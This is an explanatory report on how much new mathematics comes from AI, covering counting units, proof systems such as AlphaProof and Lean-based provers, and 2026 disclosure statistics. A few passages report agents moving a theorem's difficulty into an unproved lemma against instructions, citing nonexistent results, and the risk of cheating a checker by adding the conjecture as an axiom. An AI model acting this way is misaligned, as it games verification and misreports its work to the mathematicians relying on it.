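# How Much New Mathematics Comes from AI, and Whether the Balance with Human Mathematicians Can Last

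## What counts as new mathematics, and how can its source be measured?

Mathematical research means finding and proving new statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects, and building the theories in which those statements make sense. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved by logical steps from axioms, the agreed starting points, or from earlier theorems. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or disproved. For more than a century, it was a conjecture that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It became the four colour theorem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to a large but finite number of cases and having a computer check them.

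For decades, people usually supplied the strategy and computers supplied speed. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can write and reason in ordinary language, mathematics and code, have upset that division of labour. In July 2025 they reached gold-medal standard in a competition for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

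The percentage of new mathematics that comes from AI depends on what we count as one piece of mathematics and how much AI must contribute to a piece for it to count as coming from AI.

Most pieces of new mathematics appear as papers. Journals ask referees, who are other specialists in the area, to read a paper before publication, and this can take a long time. Many mathematicians don't wait and post a preprint, the version from before refereeing, on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not check proofs. This makes arXiv the earliest public record of new mathematics, though the record includes mistakes.

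### The stages of research

A paper records the end of a longer process. Someone has to choose a problem, which takes skill because most questions are either too easy to matter or hopeless. Someone also has to make the definitions and theories needed to state it. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, counts this as half of the subject and describes it as deciding "which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names".

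The next step is to search for a proof, and competition problems are a poor guide to what that involves. A competition has a fixed syllabus, and a good student can solve any of its problems in a few hours. A research problem, as Liu points out, may be beyond every known method, or impossible to solve from the standard axioms. The search can take months or years, and one wrong lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a bigger one) wastes all the work that depends on it.

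Authors and referees then check the proof, and lately computers also verify proofs written in an exact language such as Lean. The last step is explaining the proof, which means working out why it succeeds, which idea in it is new, and how to teach it. Liu's own list has six stages, with understanding and communication as separate items and applications at the end. It forms a loop, since a result that people understand tends to suggest the next conjecture. Problem solving and verification have traditionally been the visible part, and most of the AI systems in Liu's account work on these two stages.

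### A scale of AI roles

An AI system can contribute a little or a lot to any of these stages. The scale below runs from the smallest contribution to the largest.

| Role | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Language editing | Corrects grammar, translates, formats | All of the mathematics |
| Search and code | Finds references, writes programs for calculations | All of the ideas and proofs |
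| Conversation partner | Suggests approaches, points out errors | Sort good suggestions from bad, build the proof |
| Help with a lemma | Proves one step or fills in a sketch | Find the main idea and plan the proof |
| Guided proof | Finds decisive parts of the argument | Steer, check, throw out wrong turns |
| Autonomous result | Finds the whole proof | Supply the problem but no mathematical ideas |

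Liu's notes include a declaration that AI tools fixed typos and grammar, produced the tables and helped to find references. These uses fit the top two rows. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) gives examples for the middle rows. Johannes Schmitt, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich, found during 2025 that language models had become worth talking to even though much of what they told him was wrong. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, produced a guided proof. In October 2025 he took up a question from 1983 about whether a certain method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept giving him false proofs that contained correct and useful pieces. Ryu fed those pieces back and, after about 12 hours of work over three days, had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days.

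Rethlas, a system in which one AI agent writes proofs and a second checks them, provides an example for the bottom row. Its users gave it only the statement of a problem about algebraic groups, and according to Liu, it returned a correct proof in 44 minutes.

*Disclosed AI use* means any use of AI that a paper's authors report in it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a study of such disclosures, places its main division between the second and third rows. It counts help with language, references and code as non-substantive. It counts proof construction, problem formulation, and formalization and verification as substantive, meaning that the AI worked on the mathematics itself. The division is sensible, but some of the most interesting cases are hard to classify. Jordan Ellenberg and four colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, to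 look for extreme values of a quantity attached to permutations. The resulting program built large hypercubes, a structure that nobody had asked for and nobody had noticed in some fifty years. A paper could disclose this as help with code, which would count as non-substantive.

One paper can also belong in two rows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a Google model to prove a simple case of a pattern they had spotted in geometry. The proof revealed a structure they hadn't seen, which they used to sketch the general argument, and the model then filled in the details. Filling in the details was more or less help with a lemma. The first proof contributed something bigger, and Vakil himself couldn't say whose idea it was, asking, "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?"

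Even the people involved can't always tell where a result came from, and outsiders have less evidence. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence can support. Submission counts show how much work reaches readers and moderators. Vocabulary typical of AI shows how its style spreads across a population of papers. Authors' statements show the AI use they are willing to report under current norms. An account of who did the proof or the formalization shows involvement in the task, though it needs separate validation. The lasting value of a result takes years to judge. Nee and colleagues warn that these can change at different rates, so a jump in one doesn't measure another.

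Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, avoids software that claims to detect AI text because its calibration is uncertain and drifts as models change and authors adapt. Such software is likely to do worst where a model produced the results as well as the prose, which is the case of interest here. This leaves disclosure as the most direct evidence of the AI share, the fraction of a stated kind of output that rests on AI's mathematical work, although authors can choose not to disclose AI use.

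### Units, and one year counted five ways

Suppose all authors told the truth. The share would still depend on the unit.

An imaginary field produces 100 papers in a year. People did all the mathematics in 90 of them, which contain two theorems each. The other 10 rely on mathematical work by AI and contain 12 theorems each, because a machine can keep proving variants of the same result. Five papers, four of them AI papers, each solved a long-standing open problem. A panel of experts gives 10 points to each of these five, 40 points to a paper in which one mathematician built a new theory, and 1 point to every other paper. Each human paper took 500 hours, while each AI paper took 200 hours of machine time and 300 hours for people to check the proofs and write them up.

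| Unit | AI's part | Whole field | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Theorems | 120 | 300 | 40% |
| Open problems solved | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Importance points | 46 | 184 | 25% |
| Hours of work | 2,000 | 50,000 | 4% |

Every row describes the same year. Depending on which row they used, a newspaper could report that AI does 80% of the field's mathematics and a sceptic could say 4%, both with correct arithmetic.

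The last row is the oddest, because an hour of machine time isn't comparable to an hour of human work. One could instead credit the AI with the hours people would have needed to do its part. If that were 4,800 hours per paper, the AI would have contributed the equivalent of 48,000 hours, the same as the people worked, and its share would be 50%. But nobody knows how long people would have needed to find the AI's proofs themselves.

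The other units also have problems, as examples from 2026 show. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors and grouped them into 372 families of results, so the same release could count as 722 pieces of mathematics or 372. A count of arXiv papers would include only the manuscripts that someone posted there. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. In a count of papers, one of the most famous results in the history of mathematics would therefore count the same as a routine extension of a known lemma, or not count at all.

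Open problems seem a firmer unit because someone wrote them down before the AI arrived, but a problem is often called open only because nobody has noticed an existing solution. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of problems, and in January 2026 an OpenAI model produced proofs of several that were labelled open. One of them, number 397, had already appeared as an exercise in the selection test for China's 2012 olympiad team. Lists of problems also favour questions that fit in a sentence or two. Building a theory rarely solves a listed problem, so counting solved problems leaves out a kind of work that mathematicians prize.

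### How much mathematics people produce

Measuring AI's share of new mathematics requires an estimate of the total, and mathematicians have long wondered how large that total is. In his autobiography, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, Stanislaw Ulam recalled speaking at Princeton on the twenty-fifth anniversary of John von Neumann's computer there and silently estimating how many theorems journals publish each year. Listeners then made a more careful estimate, multiplying the number of journals by issues per year, papers per issue and theorems per paper, and arrived at nearly 200,000 a year. Ulam was troubled that nobody could survey so many theorems, so it was unclear who could judge which ones mattered.

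Current measures of new mathematics count papers. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2024* lists 43,442 mathematics articles and 8,634 cross-lists, which are papers that belong mainly to another field. Nee and colleagues count 55,753 entries for 2025, including cross-lists, about 7% more than in 2024.

zbMATH Open, a database that indexes and reviews mathematical literature, casts a wider net. It covers applications as well as pure mathematics, and many papers whose authors never use arXiv. It gained around 120,000 records a year according to *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library* (2024), and FIZ Karlsruhe's *Annual Report 2025*, from the institute that runs it, puts production at 133,975. Its editors do filter. After 2010 the number of nominally mathematical papers shot up, partly because of predatory publishers, and the database began to insist on genuinely new results, as Hulek and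 Teschke, in *How do mathematicians publish?* (2023), explain.

Estimating the number of theorems in these papers requires a guess about how many each one contains. With an average of two, 133,975 papers contain about 270,000 theorems, and with an average of five, about 670,000. Ulam's figure has the same weakness. This uncertainty is a good reason to count papers rather than theorems when comparing one year with another.

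The years up to 2025 make the best human baseline. Contaldi counted arXiv's mathematics papers without a computer-science listing and found steady growth of about 7% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, then a sharp break in March 2026. There were 3,945 such papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. Some people certainly used AI before the break, but chatbots had no detectable effect on the number of papers outside computer science. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, so later counts depend on that limit as well as on how many papers people write.

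### Why the count says little about value

Theorems are easy to produce if they don't have to be interesting. "8 is greater than 7" is a theorem, and a short program could quickly print a million more like it. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. He wrote in a 1994 essay, which Collas takes as a starting point, that "what we are producing is human understanding".

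Collas goes further, arguing that the real product of mathematical work is understanding, and that theorems and proofs are a countable by-product that machines now mass-produce. On this view, even a precise count of AI's share of theorems does not measure its contribution to understanding. That seems right for most theorems but too strong for a few. Many results depend on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a correct proof of it makes them unconditional, even if nobody understands the proof yet. Collas does grant that theorems are valuable as a means of passing on understanding.

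The natural fix is to weight results by importance, but the weights are hard to determine. A problem's fame is not an adequate measure. In July 2026, for example, Alpöge and an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known statement about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

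Citations are the usual substitute, but Hulek and Teschke, who edit zbMATH Open, have little faith in them. They compared citations to Fields medallists with citations to the mathematicians on a commercial list of highly cited researchers. The listed researchers had more citations in total, but about 29% of theirs came from themselves or their direct co-authors, compared with about 9% for the medallists. Mathematical papers also collect citations for an unusually long time, so counts for recent papers are close to useless. Useful counts for the results of 2026, whether by people or AI, are still years away.

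## How does an AI system find a proof, and how is the proof checked?

AI systems find proofs in two ways. In the informal approach, a language model writes an argument in ordinary language, and a person has to read it to check whether it is right. In the formal approach, a system writes the proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems of both kinds now use general-purpose language models, so the main difference is whether a person or a computer checks the proof.

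### Proofs in ordinary language

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A hard problem needs more work than fits in a single stretch of text, so researchers surround the model with a harness, which is software that selects what the model reads next, runs the programs and searches it requests, and stores its notes. The model and its harness together are called an agent.

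Ernest Ryu told Quanta Magazine that he had to act as the verifier of ChatGPT's proofs. Rethlas, the system with the 44-minute proof, hands that job to a second agent. Liu describes its procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The generating agent works out small cases, looks for counterexamples and drafts several plans for breaking the problem into smaller goals.
2. It pursues competing plans in parallel. If they all fail, it looks for the obstacle they have in common and plans again.
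3. It writes a draft as a series of lemmas with proofs, ending with the theorem in its original wording.
4. The second agent referees the draft and returns a list of errors, gaps and possible repairs.
5. The generating agent revises, and the cycle repeats until a referee finds no errors and no gaps.

The referee receives the draft and its references but not the reasoning behind them, because a model that checks its own proof removes few of its mistakes. Rethlas also turns off literature search in every other round, so that the model alternates between working alone and using published results.

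Larger systems organise many agents into something like a research group. In Danus, a coordinator hands out small problems, and every claim that passes the referee joins a shared graph that records which facts depend on which. If a claim later turns out to be false, the system can delete it and everything that depends on it. In one run of about five days, Danus established 3,157 facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. Its successor Pharos, with a stronger model, took 20 hours to find a new proof of a known theorem in geometry, and the final version used only 4 of its 273 facts. Pharos then writes the paper itself. It makes an outline, assigns each section to a writer with its own referee, and has another referee read the whole paper.

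The weak point is the referee, which is also a language model. Even the 44-minute proof contained a bad citation. The proof relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires agents to quote any outside result in full. The agent instead cited a freely available survey, whose version of the theorem leaves out the part the proof uses.

An AI referee catches more invalid proofs when it uses more computing. OSVerify has one agent suggest possible errors and another judge whether each is real. Its developers tested it with a deliberately weak model on proofs for research-level problems, allowing it to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. It caught 58% of the invalid ones, while a majority vote among 16 ordinary model referees caught 36%. A stronger model should do better, but passing such a referee is evidence that a proof is right and doesn't guarantee it.

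### A Lean proof, line by line

Lean removes that uncertainty about the steps. It is a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proofs. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies definitions and theorems that new proofs can use. Authors usually build a proof out of tactics, which are commands that change what is left to prove.

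The short theorem below states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

```lean
theorem swap_example : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

| Line | What it does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem … := by` | States the theorem (∀ means "for all", ∧ "and", → "implies") and opens the proof | The whole statement |
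| `intro P Q h` | Takes any two statements P and Q, assumes that both hold, and names this assumption `h` | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the "and" into its two halves | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.right` | Proves Q with the second half of `h` | P |
| `exact h.left` | Proves P with the first half of `h` | Nothing |

If the fourth line contained `h.left`, Lean would reject it and report that the line provides a proof of P where a proof of Q is needed. A formal prover, an AI system that searches for proofs in a language such as Lean, uses these error messages to choose its next attempt.

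The tactics also build a proof term, a complete record of the argument, which the kernel checks. For this theorem the term can be as short as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel rejects a faulty term, so it doesn't matter how strange the search was or whether a tactic has a bug.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A prover can use it to outline an argument, check that the pieces fit together, and fill in the missing proofs later.

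### AlphaProof and learning from checked proofs

AlphaProof, a formal prover from Google DeepMind, treats Lean as a game for one player. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it works. A position in the game consists of the current assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals remain. A neural network reads the position, proposes promising tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program then explores a tree of possible continuations, choosing at each position the tactic *a* with the highest score. Slightly simplified, the score is

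score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + *c* · π(*a*) · √N / (n(*a*) + 1)

Here π(*a*) is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of visits to the position, n(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the tactic there, and *c* controls how widely the search explores. Q(*a*) equals γ^(*k*−1), where *k* is the estimated number of steps to the end of the proof and γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that finished the proof would have a Q of 1, and one with an estimated five steps to go would have a Q of 0.66. The second term is large for a likely tactic that the search has barely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries that tactic. The search therefore starts by relying on the network's guesses and gradually relies more on its own findings.

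Some tactics split a goal into several, as `constructor` does above, and all of them must then be proved. AlphaProof gives priority to the goal that looks hardest. This saves work, since proofs of the easier goals are useless if it can't prove the hardest one.

The network first trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib. It then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and adjusts itself so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. This required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the developers used another language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into multiple Lean versions each, about 80 million in all. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

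Mathematics suits this training because proofs can be checked automatically and reliably. A system can make millions of attempts without a human grader, and it isn't rewarded for writing something that merely sounds right. The translator got only 60% of a sample of olympiad problems right, but even a mistranslated problem is useful because it is still a precise statement that the prover can prove or refute.

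Models on the informal route also learn from checked answers, but the checks are weaker. A program can compare a model's final number with the known answer, but the model may have reached the right number by bad reasoning. Other methods compare the model's steps with a reference proof. Neither check works on an open conjecture, because there is no known answer or proof to compare against.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the question. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them until it can solve the original. It solved 28% of a held-out set of problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, using two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. It solved 56% using 500 chip-days per problem, most of them for this extra training.

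### History: from GPT-f to gold medals, 2020–2025

In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced GPT-f, which used a language model to suggest one proof step at a time. Later systems searched for proofs more effectively or generated whole proofs at once, but for years they failed on many school-level problems. On miniF2F, a set of problems mostly from school competitions, a successor to GPT-f solved 37% and a 2022 system called HyperTree Proof Search solved 41%. AlphaProof later solved over 99% of a corrected version of the set.

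In July 2024, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had to translate the non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three it solved.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them. Google's result was officially certified. Aristotle and Seed-Prover, which write formal proofs, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems that year.

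### General models with Lean as a tool

As general models improved, formal provers needed less special training. Eureka, a public service that completes Lean proofs, is the newest formal prover with detailed documentation. It runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model that anyone can download, without extra training in Lean (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, *Eureka*, 2026).

A user submits a Lean file with `sorry` where the proof should go. On each turn, the model receives its instructions and the record of its work so far, reasons in ordinary language, and can request an action. It can search Mathlib, edit the file, or have Lean test up to 32 candidate steps at once. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. If the run ends without a proof, a new run starts from the saved file and notes.

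When the agent submits a proof, a separate program called Comparator rebuilds both the original file and the submitted one. It checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both, rejects any leftover `sorry` or unapproved axiom, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

Because Eureka runs an openly available model, its developers could study the full text of the model's reasoning. In mathematics, 59% of the reasoning falls in the first third of a run. After that, the model mostly tests small steps. A quarter of all turns contain actions but no reasoning.

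Eureka proved 670 of the 672 Putnam problems in a standard collection, at about 17 cents each at list prices with failures included. AlphaProof proved 56%, but the newer model may have seen some of these old problems in training, so the advance may be smaller than it looks. This is less of a concern with a 2026 set of graduate-level problems on random processes. The results on that set show that a formal prover still depends a great deal on the library of existing definitions, Mathlib. Eureka proved 111 of the 114 problems that existing definitions could state directly, but only 243 of the 336 whose statements had to assume properties of objects missing from Mathlib.

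AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that combines a general model with AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) traces one of its searches on an open problem, Erdős problem 125. The problem concerns the sums of two numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and one that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The problem is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N eventually stays above some fixed positive fraction.

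The agent conjectured that the answer was no and wrote a proof outline with holes. AlphaProof filled all of them except the central lemma. The agent then split that lemma into smaller ones that locate where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4 and then bound the gaps between sums there. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof filled every hole.

In failed runs, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in other words, even when its instructions forbade this. It also justified gaps by citing published results that do not exist. A tired referee might miss either problem in an ordinary paper, but in Lean the unproved step remains marked `sorry` and the proof does not pass.

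The most elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus also keeps a population of drafts, ranks them and develops the promising ones. It solved nine Erdős problems. A basic agent, which only alternates between the model and Lean, also solved all nine when the developers tested it on them, though at greater cost on the hardest. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general models three simple tools and a set of conjectures about integer sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had already attempted. The best model settled more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus had. His models were a few months newer, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the elaborate design, but it suggests that most of the ability now comes from the general model.

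### Joining the two routes

*Autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, connects the two routes. An informal system can look for ideas without expressing each one in Lean, and a formal system can then check the results. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math describe one such system, AxiomProver, in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). Given a problem in ordinary language, it tries to produce one file with the formal statement and another with the proof.

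A proof found in ordinary language can later be translated into Lean, as happened with Erdős problem 1051. The problem asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational when the numbers in it grow fast enough. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that works in ordinary language, solved the main case, and a paper then presented that solution with further results. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the autoformalization system of the same name turned the paper into 8,513 lines of Lean containing 111 lemmas and theorems. Proofs can also be translated from Lean into ordinary language. After AlphaProof Nexus improved a result in optimization, its developers rewrote the Lean proof as an ordinary paper.

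### What the check guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, every step is valid, so the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. The usual checks allow three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, which permits picking an element from each of infinitely many sets at once. The other two are rules about when Lean may treat two things as equal.

Anyone relying on the result still has to trust a little software, which Adamczewski lists as the kernel, the program that compares the statements, and the barriers that keep the AI agent away from both. Without the barriers, an agent could cheat, for example by adding the conjecture as an axiom or by redefining a word in it to make it trivial. When Adamczewski ran one model's proofs through two independent checkers, the checkers disagreed on only seven of 492 conjectures. In five of those cases the Lean statement had an unusual defect,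 and in the other two one checker had run out of computing resources.

A bigger risk is that the formal statement is not the one the mathematicians meant, a question known as *statement fidelity*. Suppose someone conjectures that a sequence *f* is bounded, so that one number M is at least as large as every term. Here are a correct and an incorrect version in Lean:

```lean
∃ M : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, f n ≤ M   -- one M works for every n
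∀ n : ℕ, ∃ M : ℕ, f n ≤ M   -- each n may have its own M
```

The lines differ only in the order of "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). But the second is true of every sequence, even an unbounded one such as 1, 4, 9, 16, …, because M can be the term itself. A prover would prove it at once and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show whether *f* is bounded.

The choice of number type can cause the same trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because the type has no negative numbers. *AIProver* (2026) therefore instructs its agents to choose the number type before writing anything else.

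Sometimes the original statement is false as written. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test of statement translation, lists several examples. One is that a vector turned through an angle θ ends up at angle θ from where it began. This fails for a turn of 270 degrees, because the usual angle between two vectors never exceeds 180 degrees, and the vector ends up only 90 degrees from where it began.

Most of the errors people have found, however, come from the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, at least 83% of which were translation errors. Automatic tests catch only some unfaithful translations. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) report that checking whether a statement compiles caught 41% of those in their test set, and asking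 a language model to judge caught 63%. Their method, which compares what the formal statement implies with what the original should imply, caught 90%.

AI provers have become useful for finding these mistakes, because a suspiciously easy proof often means that the statement is wrong. Problem 125 originally didn't specify which kind of density it meant. AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for ordinary density, which led the problem's maintainers to specify lower density, and the agent then solved that version too. The agent also settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it works.

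A good safeguard is to have people other than the provers write the formal statement before anyone solves the problem. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, so the people who wrote the formal proof had not chosen the statement themselves. Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is also far less work than checking a proof. A reader has to inspect only the statement and the definitions behind it, even for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

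The kernel doesn't check whether a proof is new or whether people can follow it. It would accept a proof of Erdős problem 397 whether or not the problem had already appeared in China's olympiad test. Ono and Zhang point out that a Lean file has to pass a checker, while a paper is meant to convey ideas to people. LeanMarathon's formal proofs of Erdős problems 164 and 1217 take 14,592 lines. For some of AlphaProof Nexus's results, mathematicians on the team wrote separate proofs in ordinary language, starting from an agent's drafts.

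## What share of new mathematics papers rests on work by AI?

In August 2026, about one in seven new mathematics papers stated that AI had done some of the mathematics, up from about one in seventy in March. Both figures come from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a study of authors' disclosures that separates substantive from non-substantive use of AI. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions of some kind, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. All of these figures rely on what authors chose to report, and many authors probably underreport their use of AI.

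### What authors disclosed

The researchers downloaded all 32,944 papers that appeared on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 with mathematics as their main or secondary category. They gave the text of each paper and a questionnaire to a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model looked for passages in which the authors described their own use of AI, a task that didn't require it to judge any mathematics. It answered yes or no for each of eight kinds of use, rated its confidence from 1 to 3, and supported every answer with a word-for-word quotation. For the 1,007 longest papers, it received only the first and last 150,000 characters. This probably left out few relevant passages, since authors usually put them at the end of the introduction or in the acknowledgements.

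| Month (2026) | All papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive AI use | Papers without substantive AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 250 (4.7%) | 73 (1.4%) | 5,192 |
| April | 5,097 | 281 (5.5%) | 110 (2.2%) | 4,987 |
| May | 5,525 | 430 (7.8%) | 174 (3.1%) | 5,351 |
| June | 6,106 | 570 (9.3%) | 253 (4.1%) | 5,853 |
| July | 6,464 | 961 (14.9%) | 470 (7.3%) | 5,994 |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 1,083 (24.1%) | 632 (14.1%) | 3,855 |

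Over the whole period, 1,712 papers, or 5.2%, disclosed substantive use of AI. AI helped construct a proof in 1,225 of them, formalize or verify one in 427, and formulate the problem in 146, while 289 mention other research help. These groups overlap. Editing was the most common use, with 2,108 papers mentioning help with language or formatting. Another 1,229 mention help with code, almost the same number as mention help with a proof.

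Among papers that disclosed any AI use, the share that used it for the mathematics itself rose from 29% in March to 58% in August. Mathematicians may have been using AI for more of the mathematics, or those who already did so may have begun to disclose it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because in June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asked mathematicians to disclose their tools. So the tenfold rise from 1.39% to 14.09% combines growth in AI use with growth in disclosure, and nobody has separated the two.

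The labels also need checking. The researchers searched the papers for names of AI models, which left about 5,000 candidates. They recruited more than ten volunteers to fill in the same questionnaire by hand for a sample of these. The volunteers had not finished when the study appeared, so it gives no error rate.

The study shows signs of error. The labelling model found 717 named open problems in the papers with substantive use and marked 510 of them as fully resolved, based on the papers' own descriptions. The list of the oldest ones begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The paper in question may well have formalized the old result. The study also gives the average length of a mathematics paper as 1.93 pages and 105,757 characters, though that many characters would fill more than thirty pages. Neither error directly affects the count of disclosures,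 but both are reasons to treat 14.09% as "about 14%" and to want a second count.

### Differences between fields

AI use varies greatly across fields of mathematics. The rates below are averages from March to August, so the August rates were presumably higher in most fields.

| Field | What it studies | Papers | Substantive AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | Distances and shapes | 305 | 13.1% |
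| Combinatorics | Finite arrangements and networks | 3,382 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | Whole numbers | 1,698 | 8.0% |
| Classical analysis | Functions, series and integrals | 547 | 7.9% |
| Algebraic geometry | Shapes that polynomial equations define | 1,462 | 6.5% |
| Probability | Random processes | 1,712 | 6.4% |
| Optimization and control | Best choices under constraints | 2,554 | 2.9% |
| Analysis of partial differential equations | Equations for heat, waves, fluids and the like | 3,035 | 2.2% |
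| Numerical analysis | Methods of approximate calculation | 2,195 | 1.9% |

Combinatorics supplied 397 of the 1,712 papers, nearly a quarter, though it accounts for only about a tenth of all submissions. Many of its problems take a sentence to state and have answers that can be checked piece by piece, which suits the systems described in the previous section. The field also has long public lists of open problems. Of the 50 oldest problems that the study lists as resolved, 14 are connected with Paul Erdős, who worked largely in combinatorics and number theory.

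Numerical analysts use AI despite the field's low rate. They disclosed it in 182 papers, but only 42 of those used it for the mathematics itself, compared with 397 out of 687 in combinatorics. Numerical analysts write a lot of software, and help with software counts as non-substantive. Some of the difference between fields may therefore come from the definition, and some from each field's customs about what to disclose. The study's data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

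The percentages for small fields mean very little. K-theory, a branch of algebra and topology, has a share of 7.7%, almost the same as number theory's, but that figure is based on only four papers.

### Why 14% and 6% can both describe August

In a separate count, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that 4% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in April and 25% did in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). These figures are close to the 5.5% and 24.1% in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, which gives some confidence in the total.

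In Abrishami's count, 6% of August's preprints credit AI with a substantial research contribution, less than half of the 14% with substantive use. The 14% is higher because substantive use covers any paper in which AI did some of the mathematics, even if it only proved one routine lemma or checked a finished proof for gaps.

Differences over verification and similar tasks can't explain the whole gap, because AI helped to construct a proof in 445 of August's 4,487 papers, or 9.9%. Apparently a fair number of authors credit AI with part of a proof, but not enough to meet Epoch's standard. On the scale of AI roles in the first section, the threshold for inclusion in the 6% is probably around a guided proof.

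Of new mathematics papers, 14% contain some mathematics from AI, and about 6% got a large part of their content from AI. Both are shares of all papers, including the three quarters that don't mention AI.

### September to November

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, did his own count by hand. In the week of 14–18 September he opened every new paper in the two arXiv categories he follows, classical analysis and representation theory (the study of symmetry through matrices), and read what each said about AI. He also wrote a personal email to the authors of every paper. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, gives the result for 152 papers:

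| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| Used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

His 35% is far above August's 14%. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely move the figure outside 27% to 42%. The choice of fields doesn't explain the difference either. From March to August, the substantive-use rate was 7.9% in classical analysis and 5.6% in representation theory, compared with the average of 5.2%.

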